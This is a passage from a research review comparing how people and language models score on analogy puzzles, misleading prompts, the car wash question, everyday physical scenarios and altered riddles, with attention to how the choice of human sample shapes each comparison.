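The new workers did significantly worse on problems with a two-letter step than on those with a one-letter step. This is a little surprising, because the two-letter-step problems came from Hodel and West's set, on which the Washington students had done about as well as on standard problems. Practice may be part of the reason, as it was for the students in Milan. The Washington students solved 18 problems and saw an extra example that introduced the fictional alphabet, while the workers solved six and saw only one example, which used the ordinary alphabet.

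### Students ahead of online workers

Students don't always score lower than online workers. In a related experiment by Musker and colleagues, they scored higher. In a typical problem, "square" goes with "C C C", "rectangle" with "c c c" and "circle" with "C C", and the solver has to say what goes with "oval" (the answer is "c c"). The researchers first recruited people on Prolific for $1.50 each, and later paid students at Brown University $10 each to do the task in person. The students gave the expected answer more often, by about 10 to 20 percentage points, in every condition except one, where the expected answer was debatable.

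Musker and colleagues had expected this because the students earned more, a researcher was present, and Brown selects for academic ability. Prolific workers may also have been tired of doing one study after another. They were not badly paid for their time, since $1.50 for such a short task came to about $22 an hour. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most.

Here too, the choice of people affects the human baseline's accuracy more than how far that accuracy drops. On the basic problems, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B were not significantly worse than the Brown students. Compared with the Prolific workers, they would have looked about equal or better. In another condition, the researchers replaced the related words with random ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", so only the pattern in the symbols was useful. The students' accuracy fell by about 15 percentage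 points, Claude's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60.

The students led the workers by about 10 to 20 points in each of these conditions, so using the workers as the baseline instead would change the human drop by roughly 10 points at most. Even a human drop of 25 points would be half of Claude's. The estimate is rough because only eight students took the random-word version, but the models' drops are large enough to leave some room for error.

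### Eight-year-olds as the baseline

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave simple letter-string problems to 62 adults on Prolific and to a group most people would expect to be weaker, 42 children aged seven to nine from a Dutch Montessori school. Everyone solved five problems in the Latin alphabet, then five in Greek letters and five in a made-up alphabet of symbols such as "\*", "@" and "%". The researchers read the instructions aloud to the children and told them the unfamiliar characters were "secret code" letters.

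| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Drop from Latin to symbols, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% | −1 |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% | −5 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% | 37 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% | 22 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% | 46 |

On the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o was about as good as the adults and 23 points better than the children. On symbols, the children beat every model. The children scored much lower than the adults, but neither group lost any accuracy when the letters were replaced with symbols, so the models look brittle compared with both. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with adults alone, because it shows that people don't need to be especially good at the puzzles to apply the same skill to a new alphabet.

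The procedure may have helped people's scores stay level across alphabets. The same rules appeared in the same order in each alphabet, so practice could have offset the children's difficulty with unfamiliar characters. The models could have benefited in a similar way, because their prompts included the earlier problems and their own answers. Their prompts also included a worked example that the people didn't see. But the researchers limited the models to ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, which left no room to work anything out in writing.

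The models also made different kinds of errors. Between 5% and 21% of their answers copied the change literally, such as by adding an "e" to the end of "i j k l", while the children and adults almost never did this. By contrast, the share of rule-based errors was similar for GPT-4 with code and Lewis and Mitchell's workers. The studies used different problems and sorted errors differently, so literal answers don't reliably show that a solver is unlike humans.

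### Models from 2026

Some newer models no longer fail on the reshuffled alphabet. Long and colleagues gave five of them 600 problems with a one-letter step and 600 with a two-letter step, using the same six problem types as Webb and colleagues.

| Model | One-letter step | Two-letter step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
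| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Long and colleagues tested no new people and used the 51.5% scored by Webb and colleagues' 97 workers as the human baseline for the two-letter step. Four of the five models, all but GLM-5.3, beat that baseline. The choice of baseline hardly matters for GPT-5.4, because no group of people in this dispute averaged near its 97% on an altered alphabet at this difficulty. The closest were the adults who averaged 89% on Stevenson and colleagues' shorter strings.

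The choice of human baseline matters more for a model like Qwen3.8-27B. With the two-letter step, it scores 11 points above the workers who earned $3. With the one-letter step, it scores 11 points below the 75.4% that Lewis and Mitchell's workers averaged on their simplest problems, although that average mixes several alphabets. Whether Qwen appears better or worse than people could therefore depend on which group of Prolific workers a researcher cites.

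Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so their scores measure the models' accuracy on the altered alphabet but not how much the change reduced it. A single average can also hide a severe weakness. Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of the two-step problems that required repairing a wrong letter in a sequence, but averaged about 75% on the other five problem types.

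## Imagined and measured people on misleading prompts and the car wash question

In the dispute over letter strings, every human baseline came from people who had tried the puzzles. Other claims that machines fail in unhumanlike ways rest on what researchers or the public imagined people would do. In two such cases, someone later asked real people the same questions, and the guess was partly wrong.

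### Instructions that made no difference

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether language models use instructions the way people do. They wrote more than 30 prompts for their main task, natural language inference, which is deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. One proper instruction was "Are we justified in saying that...?" Misleading prompts set a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant prompts put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, for example that boiling bonito flakes for too long makes the stock too strong. Other prompts contained only the two sentences.

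Webson and Pavlick used a thought experiment as their human baseline. They supposed that a person who understood a proper instruction would do better than one given a misleading instruction, irrelevant chitchat or no instruction. But given the same number of labelled examples, the models, including the largest GPT-3, did as well with irrelevant prompts as with proper ones. Results for misleading prompts were more mixed, but almost every model did about as well with at least some bad prompts as with good ones. The exception was T0++, a model trained on hundreds of written instructions, when it had no examples to learn from. Even T0++ scored suspiciously well with bad prompts.

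This is the reverse of brittleness, because the models kept their accuracy after a change that should have mattered. The verdict still depended on people's accuracy dropping after the same change, and Webson and Pavlick had not measured whether it did.

### The same prompts, given to people

Two years later, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested the thought experiment on people in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They split it into three assumptions: people do better on the inference task with a proper instruction than with a misleading one, an irrelevant one, or none.

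The researchers recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, all with approval rates above 98%. Each worker answered one test question with "Yes" or "No" and then four control questions, without feedback. Workers earned $0.50 plus $0.10 for each correct answer. The researchers discarded 93 of the 597 responses, from people who finished all five questions in under 33 seconds, which left 504.

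The researchers built 194 test items from 22 prompts and deliberately easy sentence pairs. For the misleading prompts, they chose pairs for which the two tasks had opposite answers, so a worker's answer showed which task they were doing. For instance, if the prompt asked whether two sentences shared a lot of words, the right answer was "yes", but the second sentence did not follow from the first.

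| A proper instruction beats... | People | T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| a misleading one | Yes | Often not, though GPT-4 came closest to people |
| an irrelevant one | No | No |
| no instruction | Yes | Yes |

The second assumption failed. When a remark about how annoying inflections are was placed between the two sentences, people were right 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. People's accuracy varied less than the models' from one irrelevant prompt to the next. People seemed to treat inference as the default task when the prompt gave them nothing else to do.

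The format of the irrelevant prompts may have helped people. These prompts still ended with the second sentence in quotation marks and a question mark, above a choice of "Yes" or "No", so it was natural to read them as asking whether that sentence was true. The prompts with no instruction had no question mark, which could partly explain why people did worse on them.

The first assumption held. When a prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored zero on the inference task. With the same prompt, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on the inference task, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%, although there were only five test items. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 followed the instructions more like people did, but inconsistently.

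Measuring people therefore removed half of the original criticism. People also succeeded with irrelevant prompts, and Webson and colleagues now considered the models' success with them more a strength than a flaw. But succeeding with misleading prompts still looked unhumanlike, at least for T0++ and Flan-T5.

### Speed, experience and feedback

The choice of workers affected the size of these differences but not their direction. When the researchers put the 93 fast workers back in, accuracy moved towards 50% for every type of prompt and the differences shrank, as the formula for careless answers predicts. When they kept only the 238 people who had answered both control questions about the misleading tasks correctly, inference accuracy under misleading prompts fell sharply. That check probably selected people who take instructions literally, so it would exaggerate the contrast with the models.

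Experience with research studies may also affect how people respond to misleading prompts. In a small pilot, 29 of 66 workers said they had never done a language-research study. Those 29 followed misleading instructions more closely than an earlier group of 67 whom the researchers had not screened for experience. The researchers considered the pilot inconclusive. If the effect is real, experienced online workers resemble the models a little more than newcomers do, perhaps because they recognise the inference task and do it whatever the prompt asks for.

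Feedback made a bigger difference. In another pilot, undergraduates answered 32 questions under a single instruction for $15 plus $0.25 per right answer. Without feedback, a student told to judge paraphrases did so and scored badly on inference. When the screen showed after each question whether the answer was right for the inference task, a student with the same instruction soon switched to inference. Among students told to judge grammar, one worked out the real task and another remained confused.

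Only eight students received feedback, so the evidence is thin. It still bears directly on the original claim, because most of Webson and Pavlick's models had also learned from labelled examples, and the closest human counterpart is a person who gets feedback. Webson and colleagues concluded that models trained on instructions largely match people in that setting and fall short only when neither has any examples. As with the students in Milan, the comparison depends on preparation, so the first assumption is right about unprepared people but doubtful about people who have learned which answers count as correct.

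### Fifty metres to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). The expected answer is "drive", because the car has to be at the car wash. The question spread quickly, along with the assumption that most people would say "drive". IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* says, "If you are human, you most likely said 'drive'".

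In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a service that gives access to many models. The prompt contained only the question, and each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Eleven chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times.

| Times right out of ten | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models) |
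| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 (GPT-5) |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The wrong answers mostly cited the short distance and the fuel saved by walking. Some right answers had equally poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the first run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes. On the next ten runs, it repeated this argument but chose "walk".

Wunderlich wrote that "any human instinctively knows you must drive", but readers objected that people would fail too. So Wunderlich asked Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, to put the same forced choice to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% said "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected.

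Seven models beat the human figure of 71.5%. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and Wunderlich concluded that it was about as reliable as the average human. But GPT-5's score measures how often one model gives the right answer across repeated runs, while the human figure is the share of people who gave the right answer when asked once. Perhaps most of those people would say "drive" every time and the others never would. Ten runs are also too few to estimate a model's accuracy precisely, since seven right answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

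The models' pooled answers are more comparable to the human figure. Over the 530 repeated runs, the models said "drive" 106 times, or 20%, far below the human 71.5%, although the 53 models included many small and old ones. Pooling people's answers by majority vote raises the human baseline. A majority of five randomly chosen respondents would say "drive" about 86% of the time, and a majority of the full 10,000 did. Even the two models that were right eight times out of ten would fall slightly short of the five-person baseline.

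### Who the 10,000 were

Rapidata recruits its respondents through mobile apps. According to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, users of apps such as Duolingo or Candy Crush can do a short task instead of watching an advertisement, and 50% to 60% choose the task. The company says it reaches 15 to 20 million people and tracks them with anonymous identifiers.

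Rapidata's respondents receive no money and answer questions to skip an advertisement. Teikari (2026) argues in *Rapidata vs. Prolific*, the company's own comparison of the two services, that the lack of payment reduces the incentive to game the system. But it also meant that respondents had no obvious reason to prefer a right answer about the car wash to a quick one. Webson and colleagues' workers, by contrast, earned a bonus of a fifth of their base pay for every correct answer.

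Rapidata tests respondents on questions with known answers, both when they join and among later tasks, and keeps a running reliability score for each person. According to its documentation, customers can also restrict a job by country, phone language, age or gender, or use an audience that has first passed qualifying examples. The open "global" audience is the fastest but has only baseline quality. Wunderlich reports no restrictions and does not specify the audience, so the 10,000 respondents could include many people who read English poorly. Uncertainty about who they were matters much more than sampling error, which is only about one percentage point either way with so many respondents.

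### Guessing, ambiguity or the same mistake

Suppose that every attentive person said "drive" and everyone else picked a button at random. Guessers are right half the time, so the formula for careless answers becomes

0.715 = (1 − c) + 0.5c,

and c, the share of people guessing, is 57%. To save the claim that anyone who reads the question gets it right, more than half of the respondents must not have read it.

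That is a lot, even for people waiting to get back to a game. Teikari gave Rapidata's unfiltered respondents 300 easy questions about which of two pictures matched a line of text. They were right 91.6% of the time, compared with 98.0% for paid workers on Prolific. By the same formula, about 17% of the Rapidata answers were guesses. If 17% also guessed on the car wash question, about 76% of the people who didn't guess said "drive" and 24% "walk".

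The picture questions are an imperfect guide. Some of those errors were probably honest miscounts, which would make 17% too high, but more people may get a text-only question wrong than one with pictures.

Careless people may also not guess at random. Someone who skims the question, notices "50 meters" and presses "walk" will always be wrong. If all careless people did this, the whole result could be explained by just 28.5% of respondents being careless. If 17% of respondents did it, about 86% of the attentive people would have said "drive". The attentive human score could therefore plausibly be anywhere from the mid-seventies upwards, depending on how careless people answer.

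Other readers blamed the question. Wunderlich, posting as felix089, discussed the test on the forum Hacker News in a thread titled *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. One commenter argued that a sensible person would ask where the car is now, or whether the asker means to drive a different one. Another suggested that "the car wash" could be a bottle of cleaning fluid at the end of the driveway. On this view, someone who pressed "walk" may have imagined a situation in which walking made sense, and the forced choice ruled out the best reply, asking what the question meant. Someone posting for Rapidata conceded that it was a trick question.

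Ambiguity could explain some of the human "walk" answers, but it is a weak defence of the models. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, it corrected itself every time. Firestone would call this a failure of performance, because the model had the necessary knowledge but had not used it.

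People may make this mistake too. An attentive person can go straight from a short distance to "walk" without assuming anything unusual about where the car is. One commenter complained that nobody had asked the respondents for their reasons, without which we can't tell a hasty mistake from an unusual reading. Another wondered how Rapidata's respondents would do on "what is 1 + 1". A control question like that would have measured carelessness directly. Random guessing alone is a poor explanation, because it would require more than three times as much guessing as the picture questions suggest. A mixture of skimming, honest mistakes and odd readings is more likely.

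The imagined baseline was therefore too high for these respondents, and "no person would say that" is false of them. The 33 models that never said "drive" still did worse than the respondents. GPT-5's seven out of ten is ordinary for this group and looks absurd only when compared with a person who is always right.

### Benchmarks that assume people would pass

Larger tests soon followed, some without a measured human baseline. Tang (2026) collected 100 brainteasers in *BrainBench* and called them "trivially easy for humans". One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street, and Tang writes that every human immediately recognises the answer. Tang cites Wunderlich's test, whose human result was already public, and acknowledges *BrainBench*'s lack of a formal human baseline as a limitation.

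The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. On the questions most like the car wash, the eight models averaged 40%. All eight models failed the same three of the 100 questions every time, which Tang interprets as shared blind spots. Those questions could also have disputable answers, and testing them on a few dozen people could have shown which explanation is right.

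In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil for reasons the researchers treat as common knowledge. In one kind of request, someone plans to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A model passes if it points out the problem and refuses to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%, while the weakest of the 12 models passed 8.8%.

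Experts wrote the first examples, and language models generated and checked the rest. Ordinary people did not try the items at any point in the construction process. The process kept requests that a strong model had failed, and if the model spotted a trap too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. Wu and colleagues say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. But this process makes it less obvious that the items are easy for people. A hurried reader might well miss an impossible step that several rounds of rewriting have buried among prices and schedules.

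### Testing with and without the hidden condition

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did test people in *The Model Says Walk*. They also saw that a model that always recommends driving would get the car wash question right without considering the car. So instead of asking only the trick version of each question, they wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removed the hidden condition and reversed the right answer.

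The human baseline came from 22 trained annotators who earned $35 an hour. Five of them judged each version, and no one saw two versions of the same scenario. The table shows how often people and some of the ten models chose the action that the hidden condition requires.

| Solver | Condition present | Condition removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 96.5% | 9.8% | 87 |
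| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |

All ten models made more errors when the hidden condition was absent than when it was present, so their more common mistake was being too cautious. A test made up only of trick questions would have missed this. The human figure of 71.5% has the same weakness, because Rapidata's respondents never saw a version in which walking was right, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The figure shows how accurate they were on one question, but not whether the hidden condition lowered their accuracy.

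The annotators' 96.5% is also too high to represent people in general, as Li and colleagues point out. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five annotators agreed on the answer, so no scenario in the final set could have a human score below 80%. They excluded 24 of the 141 candidates for recorded reasons, and one of these has the same catalogue number as the car wash scenario in their earlier, larger benchmark. It failed validation even after a rewrite. This only weakly supports the complaint that the question is ambiguous, because a candidate could also fail for unnatural wording or a problem with another version of it.

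### Models after February 2026

The original question soon became a poor test because, an IBM researcher told IBM's reporter, models had already learned it from the web. New questions of the same type were still difficult for many models. Li and colleagues tested ten models, as they stood in July 2026, on scenarios with hidden conditions. When the condition was that an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, the models chose correctly in 73% of their answers, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of its answers to these scenarios. When asked about crossing the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly said "drive" 46% of the time on average. However, two of the ten models had perfect or near-perfect scores on every kind of condition.

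The choice between the two human baselines matters a great deal here. The models' average of 73% is about the same as the app users' score on the car wash question, but more than 20 points below the annotators' score. Neither comparison is fair, because the app users answered a different question and the annotators' score covers every kind of condition in a set that their own agreement helped select.

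The text around the question can matter more than the model. Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 trials of the bare question. When the prompt gave it a role and made it state the situation and the task before answering, it recommended driving in 17 of 20. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials of a repeat test with those reasoning steps alone. When the same steps were inside two versions of a longer prompt from a working product, it was right in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with the other.

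## Online workers and campus volunteers on everyday reasoning and altered riddles

Rapidata's respondents answered only one question, so their answers can't show how often people and models make the same mistakes. Two research teams tested this in 2026 with many more questions and reached opposite conclusions. One found that online workers struggle with the same questions as models, and the other found that campus volunteers and models err in opposite directions.

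### Soup on the table

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether people are more consistent than language models. When a model solves one version of a problem but fails another with the same structure, critics often conclude that it is only matching patterns, while people reason from an abstract understanding of how the world works. Studdiford and Lupyan questioned this inference.

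The researchers wrote 433 short scenarios, each with a blank and two options for filling it. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". In the altered version, the soup is on the table, so it should keep cooling even when Ali turns on the stove. A third version says that the soup got colder and asks where it was.

The human baseline came from Mechanical Turk workers screened by CloudResearch. Of the 162 recruited, the researchers excluded 20 who failed more than one of five attention checks or averaged less than a second per answer. The other 142 answered 55 scenarios each and averaged 71%, where guessing would earn 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%.

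When the soup was on the stove, 85% of people answered correctly, but only 31% did when it was on the table. Yet 95% could work out that soup that got colder must have been on the table. Taken together, the 46 models also did well on the stove version and badly on the table version.

The soup is an extreme case based on few answers. Each scenario went to about 18 people on average, and 31% is what 5 right answers out of 16 would give. Sixteen people guessing at random would do that badly about one time in ten. Whole categories of scenarios are better evidence. When an action changed an object's state in the usual way, people were right 92% of the time, compared with 79% when a small edit removed the effect. For changes of position, the figures were 88% and 70%. People's accuracy therefore typically fell by 13 to 18 points, compared with 54 for the soup.

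Another set of scenarios changed only the object. With coffee on the table instead of soup, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so with stew.

To compare the kinds of errors people and models made, Studdiford and Lupyan checked whether both found the same scenarios hard. The closest match to people was gemma-4-12b, a fairly small Google model that scored only 61%. Across 22 groups of scenarios, its confidence in the right answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. This figure is at the high end because the researchers picked the model as the best match, but they found the same tendency across the 42 models with downloadable weights. The two models that beat people were less like them, because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

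### Asking the same question twice

An average of 71% might mean that many workers weren't trying. To check, Studdiford and Lupyan recruited a second group (70 people according to the main text, 49 according to the methods section) and, later in the same session, repeated the questions each person had got wrong. Someone guessing between two options would have an even chance of being right the second time, while someone who had misunderstood the scenario should make the same choice again.

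The correlation between people's accuracy on the first and second showings was 0.60. Getting a question wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by 3.84, after the researchers adjusted for differences in ability and question difficulty. For example, someone with a 30% chance of missing a question they had first answered correctly would have about a 62% chance if they had first answered it wrong. However, the published procedure mentions repeating only the questions people got wrong, so it is unclear where the correct first answers needed for this comparison came from.

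Random guessing also doesn't fit the scores well. Everyone in the sample had passed the attention checks, yet if attentive people were right 90% of the time, almost half of all answers would have to be guesses to bring the average down to 71%. Guessing also can't push a score far below 50%. If the figure for the stew is right, at most about 2% of those answers were guesses, since half of any guesses would have been correct.

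The retest is good evidence that participants weren't pressing buttons at random, but weaker evidence that they read carefully. Someone who skims and notices only the stove will probably press "warmer" both times, and people may also remember their first answer and repeat it.

The retest is even weaker evidence about whether people would correct themselves with more effort. The second showing came with no hint that the first answer was wrong and no extra reason to think harder, so a person with a strong first impression would probably have it again. The researchers asked people to justify their answers only after they had chosen again, and some defended wrong ones. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can step back and see such errors, and the 95% who placed the cold soup on the table suggest that most people have the knowledge they need. In Firestone's terms, the retest measures how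 stable people's performance is but does not establish whether they have the competence to answer correctly.

A better test of effort would tell people that some of their answers were wrong, pay them for each correction and let them revise. It should also repeat some questions they answered correctly, because people who know they missed every repeated question can just switch to the other option. Models should get a second chance too, like the one Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question.

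### When the wrong answer is reasonable

People may also have had a good reason to say "warmer". A cooperative reader may assume that the stove was mentioned for a reason, and infer that Ali turned it on to heat the soup. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that models lag behind people in understanding simple statements. It similarly reports that people and weaker models both had particular trouble with questions that invited a reasonable but unstated inference.

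The preprint, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), also reports that people did very well on those statements only when they could look back at the text while answering, so the procedure alone changed the human baseline. Being unable to look back can't explain people's answers about the soup, because that scenario stayed on the screen next to the two options.

Some of the other scenarios have debatable answers. In one, Ali bumps a wine glass, the wine spills on the floor, and the reader has to say whether the glass was on the floor or the table. Only 27% of people chose the official answer, the floor, but wine spilled from a table can end up there too. In another, Ali throws a bowling ball that was close by, and about 10% of people agreed with the official answer that the ball is still close. The instructions asked for the more likely option, which helps,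 but items like these make people look less accurate than they are. They also make models look humanlike for giving the same sensible answers as people, which is hardly a shared failure.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 popular riddles to remove the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

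The human baseline was 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool, who received course credit or $10 for about half an hour. Each answered three genuine and three altered riddles with pen and paper in a quiet room, and briefly explained each answer. There was no time limit. The researchers excluded 27 of the 600 answers, 8 of them because the person already knew the riddle.

Nine models answered every riddle ten times. They were prompted to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and none used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before replying.

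| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10 |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | −30 |
| People, one accepted answer per riddle | 36.7% | 77.4% | −41 |

Removing the trick from the riddles improved people's scores but lowered the models' scores on average. This is a clear case of brittleness, because the human scores show that the altered riddles were not harder. But the models varied a great deal, and the average doesn't describe the best one well: Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than people on both versions.

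Looking for a trick that wasn't there caused 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, while 57.6% of people's errors on genuine riddles came from taking the question literally. These percentages describe different riddles, although Fascendini and colleagues present them as opposite failures. A more direct comparison is on the altered riddles alone, where the models fell for the missing trick and gave an inventive answer 49.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% for people.

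More lenient scoring made the reversal smaller but did not change its direction. The researchers had planned to accept a single answer for each riddle, then found that some had other valid solutions. For example, the cowboy could have arrived just after midnight on Sunday, slept and left the same morning. Accepting such answers raised people's score on genuine riddles by 14 points and on altered ones by 3.

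### What a different sample would have changed

The two teams' participants differed in pay, supervision and probably education. When Musker and colleagues compared Brown students with Prolific workers, the students scored about 10 to 20 points higher on most problems. As a rough estimate, if campus volunteers had the same advantage on the everyday scenarios, they would average 81% to 91%, close to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The claim that the best models outperform people could therefore depend on which people were tested.

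The claim that people are brittle too is safer. Twenty extra points would lift the score for soup on the table to only about 51%, and students would presumably do better with the soup on the stove as well. The drop would disappear only if students gained much more on the altered scenarios than on the standard ones. That could happen if the workers' errors came from hasty reading, a possibility the retest doesn't rule out.

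Conversely, online workers would probably have scored lower on the riddles. Random answers to an open question are almost never right, so if a fifth of the answers were careless, people would score about 40% on genuine riddles and 64% on altered ones. The altered score would fall to the models' average if 37% of answers were careless, and people would still do better on altered riddles than on genuine ones.

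Workers who pasted the riddles into a chatbot could reverse the result by submitting the models' mistakes as their own. Pen and paper in a supervised room made that difficult. Studdiford and Lupyan collected their main data in January 2025, before AI agents that can complete surveys were widespread, and found no separate cluster of participants whose answers looked suspiciously like a model's.

### Familiar stoves and memorised riddles

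Differences between the tasks explain more of the disagreement than differences between the samples. People and models may both answer from familiar patterns, but they are familiar with different things. The soup question misleads both because both have learned that stoves heat food, while the altered riddles mainly mislead solvers that have memorised the originals.

Fascendini and colleagues tested this by giving each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asking it to complete the riddle word for word. The best models reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the genuine version and the less often it solved the altered one. Few volunteers reported knowing the riddles. People who know them by heart might well answer that the horse is called Sunday before they notice the word "Monday". The rule for excluding familiar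 riddles removes such people's answers from the human baseline, but it removed only eight, so it can hardly have changed the averages.

The other team, Studdiford and Lupyan, looked for patterns of this kind inside the models by examining attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation that determined the answer, such as "north of" or "south of". Switching off the content-sensitive heads in gemma-4-12b made its answers much less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads reduced this similarity less than switching off heads at random.

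This is good evidence that the model resembled people because it reacted to content. The claim that people also answer by matching patterns is inferred from their errors, since no one tested it by disabling a mechanism in the participants. The researchers also couldn't inspect the strongest closed models, whose errors were less humanlike.

The choice of models also contributed to the disagreement. Most of the 46 models in the soup study were small or old, going back to a version of GPT-2, and the study's conclusion that models err like people describes them better than it describes GPT-5.2. The riddle study used mainly large recent models, and only GPT-4.1 was in both studies.

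Extended reasoning might have narrowed the gap on the riddles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) used 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles to compare models that reason at length with models from the same companies that don't. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% and GPT-4o 29.5%, a difference of 30 points. The difference was 10 points for Google's models and 8 for Anthropic's. Gains of 8 to 30 points would raise the nine models' average on altered riddles from about 51% to between 59% and 81%, at best matching the Princeton volunteers. This estimate is rough because the puzzles were different and each comparison was between two separate models, not the same model with and without extended reasoning.

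*PHANTOM RECALL* reports no scores for people who tried to solve its altered puzzles, so it can't supply a second human baseline. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that models do significantly worse than people on these puzzles, but their human evaluators only graded the models' answers. Some of the puzzles would benefit from being tested on people. In one, a condemned man has to choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. The official answer is the fire, apparently because it is in a fireplace. In the similar riddle given to the Princeton volunteers, the safe room is empty.

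### Testing both groups on both tasks

Each team filled one row of a larger experiment and left half of the cells empty:

| Participants | Everyday scenarios | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 71% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Campus volunteers | Not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

A crossed design would give both tasks to both groups, with the same instructions and pay. If the disagreement comes from the sample, the two groups' accuracy will drop by different amounts on the same task. If it comes from the task, both groups will become less accurate when the soup is moved to the table and more accurate when the trick is removed from the riddle. The second outcome seems more likely, because the first would require a lot of carelessness.

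The design also has to separate the effect of who the participants are from the effect of where they take the test. Some students could take it in a supervised room and others at home. Comparing these two groups would show the effect of supervision, and comparing the students at home with online workers would show the effect of who the participants are. The design also has to separate the effect of the answer format from that of the question itself, because the soup question offered two options while the riddles were open-ended. Some participants should therefore get the riddles with two options and describe in their own words what happens to the soup. The models should answer every version too, with extended reasoning on and off.

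Such an experiment would need roughly 600 independent answers in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups' drops. Fascendini and colleagues had about 290 per cell, and several answers from the same person provide less information than the same number from different people.

Researchers could also test whether memorizing the original riddles makes people fail as the models do. Half of the volunteers would learn the originals and their answers a week before the test, and everyone would then solve the altered versions. If the prepared volunteers gave memorized answers, such as that a horse is named after a day of the week, the models' failure would look like an ordinary effect of knowing a riddle too well. If they noticed the change and answered literally, it would be harder to attribute the difference between people and most of these models to memory.

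## Pay, attention and AI-written answers in online samples

The soup and riddle studies don't show whether people would have made fewer errors if they had tried harder. Economists usually test this by paying for right answers, and some have long suspected that the famous mistakes in psychology experiments would disappear with enough money at stake.

### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where very large rewards were affordable. Each student answered two questions of one type without a bonus, then two of another type with a bonus. About half could earn 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), a normal amount for a laboratory study. The rest could earn 13,000 shillings ($130), more than the median student's monthly income.

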